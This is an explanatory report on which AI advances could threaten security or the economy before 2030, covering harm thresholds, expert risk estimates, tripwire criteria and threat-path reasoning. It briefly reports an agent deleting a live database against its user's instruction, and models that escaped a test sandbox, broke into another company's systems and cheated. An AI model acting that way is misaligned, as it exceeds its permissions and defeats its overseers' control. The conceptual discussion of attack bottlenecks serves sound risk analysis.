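# Which AI advances are likely to threaten security or the economy in the next few years, and which are not

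## What makes an AI advance a hazard?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which normally take human intelligence, such as writing text, reading a medical scan or finding a fault in a computer program. An AI advance is any change that lets such software do more, work more cheaply, reach more people or act with less supervision. Companies and universities produce many of these every year. Many people think that most of them will do no serious harm to security or the economy for some years, and that only a small share need special care. How far they are right depends on the evidence, on how serious harm is defined and on who uses the advance.

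### Five kinds of advance

Some advances let AI do something no AI could do before, such as finding previously unknown flaws in software. In a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 such flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

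Other advances add no new ability and only make an existing one easier to use. A phone scammer once needed a talent for voices and could work on only one victim at a time. Scammers now use synthetic speech to pose as technical support staff, and have talked people into paying fees or installing malicious software, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a study by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China.

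Wider access gives more people an existing ability. The clearest example is the release of an open-weight model. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. When a company publishes the weights of a model that it used to offer only through its own website, the model does not change, but strangers can now remove its safeguards, and the company cannot undo the release.

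An advance can also give an AI system more freedom to act. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps toward a goal, using tools and accounts, with little human input. The World Internet Conference reports that in July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. A chatbot with the same knowledge but no access to the database could have given bad advice but could not have deleted the data itself.

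Specialised tools do one narrow job. For example, in 2026 researchers used language models for genomes to generate thousands of designs for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. CSIS reports that they synthesised nearly 300 of the designs and 16 worked.

Most public argument is about a different sort of system, the frontier model, which is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability at its time. Definitions vary. The World Internet Conference goes by ability alone and includes leading models in specialised fields. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the developers of the largest models, defines a frontier model as one that was designed for general use and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting later rounds of training. A genome model doesn't meet that definition, however good it is at genomes, because it isn't designed for general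 use. A model also stops being a frontier model as newer ones overtake it, even though its abilities haven't changed.

### Hazard, risk and harm

Safety specialists distinguish between hazard and risk, which are near synonyms in everyday speech. A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not it has done so. Risk is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines both terms in much the same way.

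The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. Its paper *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The deleted database was an incident, but an agent that can delete databases is a hazard as soon as somebody connects it to one.

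The OECD gives the example of a chemical plant that might explode, where the risk is greater if many people live nearby. The hazard, which is the tanks and their contents, may be identical in a city and in a desert. Similarly, if two hospitals run the same faulty AI model but only one has a doctor check each answer, the hospital without that check carries the greater risk.

Multiplying the chance of a harm by its size makes it possible to compare unlike threats. A 10% chance of losing $10 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion both come to an expected loss of $1 billion. Other dimensions of harm matter too, and the OECD's list includes how widely a harm spreads, whether it can recur and whether anyone can reverse it. For example, a firm with good backups can restore a database in an afternoon, but nobody can reverse the deaths from an epidemic.

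### Security hazards and economic hazards

A security hazard is an advance that could help someone carry out attacks or make weapons, or that could leave people unable to control an AI system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, gives working definitions. Cyber offence means enabling large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, for instance by lowering the skill an attacker needs. The weapons covered are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Loss of control means being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI also includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but calls its approach to that subject exploratory.

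An AI model can threaten security by following a criminal's instructions or by disobeying its developer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats this as an early case of dangerous ability and loss of control occurring together.

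An economic hazard is an advance that could bring sudden job loss, a financial crisis or lasting damage to the working of markets. Job loss has to be sudden to count because an occupation that shrinks over 25 years can do so mostly through retirement and young people choosing other careers, while people can lose their homes if it shrinks as much in two years. Labour market disruption, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, is not always a hazard. It covers any significant change in the availability of jobs, the skills they require or the spread of wages, and some of those changes leave workers better off.

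Whether a hazard counts as a security hazard or an economic one depends on how it causes harm, not on the kind of loss. A cyberattack that costs companies $10 billion is a security hazard, even if the only loss is money.

### How much harm is serious?

Lawmakers, companies and researchers have all had to put numbers on serious AI harm, and their numbers differ by a factor of several hundred.

In June 2024 California's legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version in which "critical harm" started at $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* notes, and the law California enacted in 2025 sets the threshold at $1 billion.

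Researchers have set higher thresholds. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) wanted to find abilities that would justify costly precautions in advance, so he looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but still real chance of causing more than $100 billion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk. They used a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then rate again. The top level of their scale, "catastrophic", starts above $100 billion or one million deaths.

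OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for dangerous AI abilities, sets the highest monetary threshold. It defines severe harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. For legal purposes, the company uses California's much lower figure.

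Now suppose that criminals with cloned voices take $500 million from bank customers over one summer.

| Who set the bar | Term | Money | People | Does the fraud wave count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (vetoed bill) | Critical harm | $500 million or more | Mass casualties | Large enough, but probably the wrong kind of act |
| State of California (law in force) | Catastrophic risk | More than $1 billion | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | No, half the size |
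| Karnofsky | Catastrophe | More than $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on the chance | No figure | No, a twentieth of the lower sum |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | More than $100 billion | More than 1 million deaths | No, but it rates as "severe" |
| OpenAI (own rules) | Severe harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Thousands dead or gravely injured | No |

SB 1047 covered damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious or violent felonies that an AI commits on its own, and other harms of comparable gravity. Telephone fraud using AI voices would probably fall outside it. The law now in force is similarly limited to harm from help with a weapon, from crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades control. A model that lawfully put a million people out of work in a year would not meet that definition,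 whatever the economic cost. Judging economic hazards therefore requires a different standard.

In this report, serious harm means about $10 billion or more in damage, or a loss of life or public order of similar weight. The dollar figure is Karnofsky's lower one, and its advantage is that a real event has reached it. NotPetya, malicious software that spread through company networks in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. If the threshold were $500 million, a single summer of heavy losses for bank customers would qualify, and large economies regularly absorb losses of that size. A threshold of hundreds of billions would exclude even NotPetya by a wide margin and make it true almost by definition that most AI advances do no serious harm.

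Financial losses are hard to compare with deaths. California pairs $1 billion with 50 casualties, or $20 million a person, while the Delphi scale implies $100,000 a person. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at the same level of their scale may not be equivalent. US regulators commonly value a prevented death at somewhat over $10 million, which is much closer to California's ratio, so $10 billion is equivalent to somewhere between 500 and 1,000 deaths. Public order has no agreed monetary value. Karnofsky could not put a dollar figure on a manipulated election but still kept persuasion on his list of concerns.

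Linked losses from one cause count together. Twenty fraud waves of $500 million each would cost $10 billion, yet none would meet a threshold that applies to single incidents, as California's does. Job losses rarely come as a single incident. Even with losses added together, it is uncertain whether fraud qualifies as a hazard. Karnofsky expects banks to respond to early attacks with better detection, some of it using the same AI, before the damage grows too large, so the later waves may not happen.

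In this report, "near term" means roughly the next three years, to the end of 2029, and the harm must occur within that period. An advance made in 2027 that first does serious damage in 2033 is therefore not a near-term hazard. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about a slightly longer period, up to late 2030. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will have stalled by 2030, and also plausible that it will have sped up dramatically. That uncertainty is a fair reason not to set a later cutoff.

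### Impressive abilities and dangerous ones

According to CSIS, an AI ability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. Voice cloning no longer impresses many people, but it removes an obstacle that used to hold back many petty criminals. AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, a remarkable achievement that did not by itself bring anyone closer to building a working weapon or robbing a bank.

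The primer describes an actor climbing a ladder toward a gate, the point at which some harmful outcome becomes feasible. The rungs are resources such as money, expertise, materials and staff, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. A model can explain uranium enrichment to a novice, but the novice still has no centrifuges, uranium or factory, and so remains far from being able to do it. A government with a civilian nuclear industry already has most of the resources it needs, and the same explanation from the same model might supply one that it lacks.

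The danger from the bacteriophage work also depends on who uses it. The work required expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so a novice with the software alone gains very little. CSIS thinks AI may add to the existing capabilities of a well-equipped laboratory or a skilled insider at one. For this reason, OpenAI distinguishes between novices and experts in its tiers for biological and chemical threats. The middle tier is for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and the top tier includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

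Finding software flaws is the hardest case to sort because attackers and defenders want the same thing from it. A criminal gang can exploit the same flaw that a company could find and fix in its own product. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and noted that such progress can strengthen defences as well as enable attacks. The hazard depends a good deal on who gets such an ability first and how quickly they can act on what they find.

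## Is it true that most AI advances will do no serious harm for some years?

This statement makes three separate claims. It says that most advances are individually harmless, that the expected damage from all of them together is small, and that this will remain so for years. The first claim is very probably right, but the total damage could still be large, and informed people disagree widely about it. The claim that this will remain so for years has the weakest support.

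### A harmless majority and a large total

Suppose that companies and universities produce 1,000 AI advances over the next few years. Of these, 990 each have an expected damage of $1 million, from errors such as wrong answers and mishandled refunds. The other ten each have a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, or an expected damage of $5 billion.

The expected damage totals $990 million for the 990 mild advances and $50 billion for the ten dangerous ones, so 1% of the advances account for about 98% of it. It would therefore be a serious mistake to conclude that AI as a whole was safe because 99% of advances were close to harmless.

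A few years without serious harm would not show whether the worry was justified either. If the ten dangers are independent, there is about a 60% chance that none of them happens. Most people would then decide that the worry had been overblown, even though the worriers had estimated the odds correctly.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 5%. If the chance were 0.1%, the ten would account for about $1 billion, and the total for all 1,000 advances would fall from about $51 billion to $2 billion. Much of the dispute over AI risk is about how large this chance is, and there is no established figure for it. It also matters whether anyone can identify the ten beforehand, because people can only take special care with them if they know which ones they are.

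### How big is the dangerous share?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to pick out such a group. It proposed safety standards, registration and perhaps licences for highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. According to the paper, these models differ from most software, and from most other AI, because dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting or noticing them. Users can also get round the safeguards on a released model, and the model can spread quickly. Meta, for example, gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

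Anderljung and colleagues did not believe that the models of 2023 had abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks. Their definition covers models that *could* have such abilities, because they wanted precautions to start before anyone knew for certain. They suggested 10^26 computing operations in training as a first rough marker, a figure California later put into law.

But their group of frontier models does not include every dangerous advance. They leave out narrow models, even very hazardous ones, because they think more targeted laws suit those better. The group also excludes less capable models that can still cause harm. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, agreed that frontier systems were a small fraction of the AI in use, but pointed out that discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly do not come from the most advanced systems.

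Several organisations have published figures that can be used to calculate what share of AI is risky, although each counted something different. Before the European Union passed its AI Act, the European Commission estimated how many AI applications would be "high-risk", which in that law means a significant threat to health, safety or fundamental rights. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) used drafts of the law to test this estimate on systems that companies were using. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* did the same for 628 German startups using the final law, and could classify 559 of them.

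US federal agencies must list their uses of AI and flag the "high-impact" ones, where the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed those lists. The research organisation RAND and a British think tank rated 57 leading AI biology tools by their potential for misuse (*Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*). Epoch AI, a research group, counts the AI models trained with more than a given amount of computation.

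| Source | What it counted | Share in the riskier group |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission (2021 estimate) | AI applications under the planned EU law | 5% to 15% |
| appliedAI | AI systems in companies, under drafts of the law | 18%, with another 40% unclear |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | German AI startups, each judged by its riskiest product | 25% |
| Brookings | Reported uses of AI in US federal agencies, 2025 | 12% |
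| RAND | Leading AI tools for biology, by potential for misuse | 23% "red", 26% "amber" |
| Epoch AI | Models in its database trained with at least 10^25 operations, to mid-2025 | About 1% |

All of these riskier groups are minorities, except that appliedAI's would reach 58% if every unclear case turned out to be high-risk. This supports the claim that most advances, by count, will do no serious harm, but the legal categories don't measure large-scale damage. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk in Europe because it can treat people unjustly, but it is hard to see how it could do $10 billion of damage. The category also depends on who uses the software. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, the same document-analysis tool might be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in a marketing department.

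The startup figure is also probably higher than one based on products would be, because a company with nine harmless products and one high-risk product counts as high-risk. The 628 startups had 2,451 uses of AI between them.

The American figure depends on how the rules are worded. In 2024 agencies had to flag any AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome, and 16.5% of uses qualified. Under the narrower wording of 2025, agencies removed the flag from 32 uses, nine of them in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. Brookings found that in more than half of those cases, the stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The list also leaves out the uses that matter most for security because, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to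 report theirs.

RAND's ratings come closest to measuring hazard because they concern what a malicious person could do with a tool. They also give the highest share, counting the amber tools, which need case-by-case assessment. That is partly because RAND looked only at state-of-the-art tools in a sensitive field. Nearly a quarter of the leading biology tools can be worrying even if the share among all AI advances is tiny.

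None of these sources estimates how many advances could do $10 billion of damage. The range from 1% to 25% suggests that people who look for risky AI usually flag only a minority of what they examine, even when they use quite different methods.

### Is the total damage small?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed case for calm. In April 2025 they published an essay that treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and later that year they restated their argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. By "normal" they don't mean harmless or predictable, and they note that chatbots' effects on some users' mental health surprised most observers.

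They make two separate arguments. The economic one is that adoption is slow, because firms have to build products, change how they work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on a given day. If adoption is that slow, job losses should also be spread over many years.

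Misuse can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption, since a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs no staff training or board approval. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance) and on how well society can withstand attacks and recover.

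Their best evidence is the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. One common type, the fuzzer, feeds a program unexpected inputs until it fails. For years, such tools have searched for flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them, including criminals. Defenders still gained more from them than attackers did, partly because a company has much deeper access to its own systems than an outsider does.

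Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a reader can consistently accept one of the two arguments and doubt the other, since the two hardly overlap. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, finds the economic picture persuasive. In May 2026 he observed that economic growth was average, unemployment was still under 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but rejects their wider conclusion.

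Thompson disagrees about safety. According to the summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he argues that every general-purpose technology brings new risks that are hard to reason about from earlier patterns. He thinks AI is an especially bad case because some of its risks emerge without even its developers knowing. He points to hacking and biology, and concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

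This objection does weaken the comparison with fuzzers. A fuzzer does one job, which its developers knew in advance, so the fact that defenders coped with it is only modest evidence that they would cope with an ability nobody had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor reply mainly that restrictions would have serious drawbacks and would gain a few months at most, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. That may be a good argument against restrictions, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. If anything, such a short lag means that dangerous abilities will spread quickly.

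Narayanan and Kapoor consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from the misuse of AI. They think AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as happened in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They believe society can manage the harm if governments invest heavily in defence, but they complain that the US federal government has so far taken little concrete action. Their forecast for misuse therefore depends on spending that, by their own account, is mostly not happening, which makes it weak support for the claim that the total harm will be small.

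### What 272 experts expect

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave numerical estimates for individual AI risks but not for all of them combined. The study ran from September to November 2025 and was published in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new precautions against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

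The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody added precautions. The five risks with the highest average severity were almost tied, at 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, no new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI with abilities such as deception or weapons design) | 21.5% | 12% |
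| Competitive dynamics (companies or states racing and releasing unsafe systems) | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Even with precautions, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. If these numbers were roughly right, the total expected loss would be substantial. A 21% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $21 billion from one category alone.

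However, the percentages are averages of what the experts believed, and Saeri and colleagues state that they are not measured frequencies. There is no record of comparable five-year periods from which to count how often AI causes a catastrophe.

One problem is the scale, which let experts call an outcome catastrophic because of its death toll, its cost or a harm with no price, such as the end of democracy around the world. Two experts who both gave false information a 13% chance may have had quite different disasters in mind. The researchers also raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial run, because some estimates showed that certain risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year. Those risks would already exceed the threshold for serious harm, although fraud and cyberattacks were expensive long before AI, and AI may not be responsible for the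 whole loss.

The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. People could nominate themselves, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Each expert rated only risks within their own specialities, so some risks had as few as 34 raters. The study cites research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters did. Its own results agree with those of forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. That would allow a true figure of 2% where the panel said 21%, though even a 2% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $2 billion.

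The categories also overlap. A biological weapon made with AI's help would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the rows together would count some disasters twice. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high overall chance like this from their results. They didn't ask about the overall chance, and the catastrophes are probably linked.

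The study doesn't contradict the claim that most advances are harmless. A category such as cyberattacks covers many advances, and a few of them could account for nearly all of its danger. But the experts did not agree on which categories contain those few. When asked to choose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, and no other risk got more votes. The experts expressed plenty of alarm, but their answers would give a lawmaker little guidance on which few risks to focus on.

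### Will it last?

In July 2025 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, which argued that companies were not very close to building AI that could threaten humanity. It said that training ever larger models was bringing diminishing returns and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. It concluded that there was "plenty of time" to make advanced systems safe.

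A year later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The month after that, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities. The commentary was about threats to humanity's survival, and a break-in at one company is far less serious. Still, these events show how quickly reassurance based on the limits of current models can go out of date.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this mistake, because they expect the effects to be gradual even if AI abilities improve rapidly. When people asked them in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, they answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it would be "pretty much like the world in 2025". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would be slow to spread, and also argues that society should prepare for risks before they become immediate. The second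 objection is persuasive even if serious harm is years away. For example, a hospital system that needs four years to replace its old software would have to start now to be ready for a danger four years away.

Much depends on whether AI becomes able to improve itself, with each model building a better successor. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of that happening by 2028 at 60%, Thompson reports. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the software. But they concede that self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong, and they expect that if it is wrong, it is probably entirely wrong. Their view is therefore less reassuring about 2029 than about 2027.

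The number of very large models is also growing fast. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models that took at least 10^25 operations to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with at least 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Many of these will be unremarkable by the time they appear, and a tenfold rise in their number doesn't mean a tenfold rise in danger. But if models of that size turn out to have a dangerous ability, far more developers will have such a model, and any one of them could make it widely available by publishing the weights.

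## What tests separate hazardous advances from harmless ones?

If only a small share of advances is dangerous, people need a way to pick them out before the damage happens. Researchers and companies have written several lists of tests for this purpose. The lists overlap a good deal, and combining them gives seven tests:

- whether a credible path leads from the advance to serious harm
- whether the advance removes a bottleneck on that path
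- how much it adds to existing tools
- how many more people can now succeed
- how large and how reversible the damage would be
- whether defenders gain as much, and as fast, as attackers
- whether a cheap countermeasure is at hand

### Karnofsky's six tripwires

Most early lists of dangerous abilities came from AI companies, which gave little explanation of how they chose the abilities. Karnofsky explained his criteria. He wanted a list for "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to have certain precautions in place if a model gains a certain ability, even if that delays the model. He calls these abilities tripwires.

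An AI ability must meet five criteria to serve as a tripwire. It must plausibly be able to endanger society beyond the dangers that society already faces. The precautions it calls for must be difficult, such as protecting a model's weights from foreign spies, because a company can take easy precautions at once. The damage without those precautions must be very large, and the lower proposed figure is $10 billion. The ability must be described clearly enough to guide a demanding test, such as whether an AI can talk an amateur through a safe task that is as hard as making a real weapon. Finally, the ability must be one that might arrive fairly soon.

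Six abilities plausibly met all five:

- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a state with moderate resources to develop far more damaging weapons of those kinds
- raising such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services
- finding or exploiting valuable new software flaws at a dramatically faster rate
- making professional persuasion dramatically more effective for each dollar spent
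- automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up

Karnofsky leaves large-scale fraud off the list because he counts only the damage that remains after people have reacted to the first incidents, and he expects banks to adapt in time. This is plausible because fraud consists of many separate thefts. Each theft gives the bank some information about the method, and the bank has a strong reason to act because it often has to refund the customer. A pandemic doesn't provide a similar series of small warnings. The argument assumes that banks can improve their defences faster than criminals can change their methods.

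Karnofsky calls his list a sketch. When he wrote it in December 2024, nobody had published an in-depth analysis of any of the threats behind it, and he thought the case for the two hacking tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others. He deliberately left out some candidates, including specialised tools for designing organisms and AI for robotics or surveillance research, so the list can't show that only six abilities are dangerous. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

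According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky has since come to see the strategy of making specific promises in advance as a mistake. His new view is about how to bind companies, and the criteria can still be useful for sorting advances.

Two other sets of criteria are close to Karnofsky's. OpenAI gives special attention to an ability if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives four criteria: added risk over existing tools, severity, a credible pathway, and harm that is very fast or irreversible. OpenAI's measurability requirement is sensible for deciding what to monitor, but it is a poor test of danger because a threat that nobody can measure may still be real. Similar criteria can also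 lead to different lists of abilities. Karnofsky's list includes persuasion, which isn't among the abilities that OpenAI tracks under its 2025 rules.

### Threat paths and the distance to harm

A threat path is the chain of steps that a particular actor must complete to cause a particular harm. A usable description of a terrorist threat path names the terrorists' skills and resources, the weapon they want, and each thing they would have to obtain or do, so "AI could help terrorists" is too vague.

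In the CSIS picture of an actor climbing a ladder toward a gate, the gate's height represents only how difficult the harm is to cause, not how bad it would be. Defacing a small company's website and defacing a large one's may be equally easy, though the second does far more damage. The likelihood of harm and its severity therefore need separate tests.

CSIS recommends that anyone testing a model for danger record six things:

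1. the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
2. the actor, and what that actor already has
3. the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
4. the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required
5. the human help and physical obstacles that remain
6. whether the same ability also strengthens the defence

CSIS calls an ability *significantly* dangerous when it lets more people cause a given harm, or lets people who could already cause it act much faster, more reliably, more secretly or on a larger scale.

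The third item is often the hardest to fill in, because it requires knowing which step currently stops most attempts. Biology has an unusually good source for this, a list of the main bottlenecks in misusing biology that a panel of the US National Academies published in 2018. The panel wrote it before today's language models existed, so it could not have chosen the bottlenecks to make those models look dangerous. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) went through the list and noted which kinds of AI might ease each bottleneck. They thought language models might help people troubleshoot one of them, "booting", or getting a working virus from a synthetic genome.

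Pannu and colleagues also criticise tests of whether AI helps people *plan* a biological attack. An attacker with a good plan still needs equipment, time and practical skill, so a model can improve the plan a great deal without making the attack much more likely to succeed.

### Seven steps

Suppose an attack has seven steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%.

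| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all seven |
|---|---|
| 50% at every step | 0.8% |
| 90% at one step, 50% at the other six | 1.4% |
| 100% at one step, 50% at the other six | 1.6% |
| 80% at every step | 21% |

Suppose an attacker must complete seven independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. An AI system that made one step certain but didn't help with the others would only double the attacker's overall chance of success. A system that raised every step to 80% would make success about 27 times as likely. Broad help can therefore matter more than one superhuman skill, which is a reason to take general-purpose assistants seriously even when no single answer they give is remarkable.

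The result is different if one step is much harder than the others. Suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of success at each of six steps but only a 2% chance at the seventh, for an overall chance of about 1%. Raising the hard step to 90% would increase the overall chance to 48%, while making the six easy steps certain would increase it only to 2%. In this case, a narrow tool for the hard step could be far more dangerous than a general assistant. Judging an advance therefore requires knowing whether the difficulty is spread evenly across the steps or concentrated in one.

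All these figures assume that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next, but in practice it usually does. Somebody who gets through the first three steps is probably skilled, and so has a better than even chance at the fourth. In the extreme case, half of all attackers can complete every step and the rest can't complete any. Each step would then have a 50% success rate across the whole group, but 50% of attackers would succeed overall, rather than 0.8%.

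Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. With three independent tries at each step, the chance per step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven rises to 39%. This favours attacks in which failure does the attacker little harm and nobody notices it. But a failed attempt may alert the police, and an error the attacker misses at the second step can ruin the next five.

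Long chains can also mislead the estimator. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, after dividing the contest into six stages with roughly even odds at each. Trump won. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in *The multiple stage fallacy* to argue that people fail to make each estimate conditional on success at all earlier stages, and that even those who know to do this rarely adjust their numbers enough. Someone who keeps adding stages and is reluctant to give any of them a high probability can make almost any event look impossible.

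The blogger jefftk, whose own estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* that multiplying probabilities is sound if each is conditional on the earlier ones, as he said his were. That seems right. For a threat path, the relevant probability at step five is that of success by someone who has already completed steps one to four, which is often much higher than for a random member of the public.

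### How much does AI add, and for how many people?

Marginal risk is the risk that an advance adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made it central to the debate over open-weight models. Their method is to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They applied it to seven studies of how people might misuse open models and found that six had left out part of the analysis. Those six couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though their findings may still be correct.

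They also worked through two cases, and judged the added risk to be low for open models that find software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the added risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but it took skill, whereas an amateur could now use a model adapted to depict a particular person. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop, and users can easily remove the safeguards.

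The image case shows why marginal risk can't be the only test. The harm to victims is grave, but it seems unlikely to reach $10 billion. In the software case, the answer was only good for a while, because it rested on a stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of ability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A low marginal risk in early 2024 is weak evidence about a model that may have that ability.

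Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Sharks kill about ten people a year or fewer, so a 5% rise would mean less than one extra death. Similarly, AI that doubles a tiny danger may matter less than AI that adds a few per cent to the cost of ordinary cybercrime.

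The risk depends on how many people attempt an attack as well as how much AI helps each of them. If ten groups attempt the seven-step attack with a 0.8% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 8%. If AI raises each group's chance to 21%, the overall chance becomes about 90%. If AI instead leaves each group's chance at 0.8% but leads 100 groups to try, the overall chance is 54%. A cheaper or more widely available tool can therefore be a hazard just by increasing the number of attempts.

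Of the people an AI advance makes more capable, only those who want to do harm add to the threat. Karnofsky notes that few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon and that even fewer would want to. If AI supplies the expertise, the main limit becomes the number of people who want to do harm, and nobody knows that number well.

### Damage, defence and cheap countermeasures

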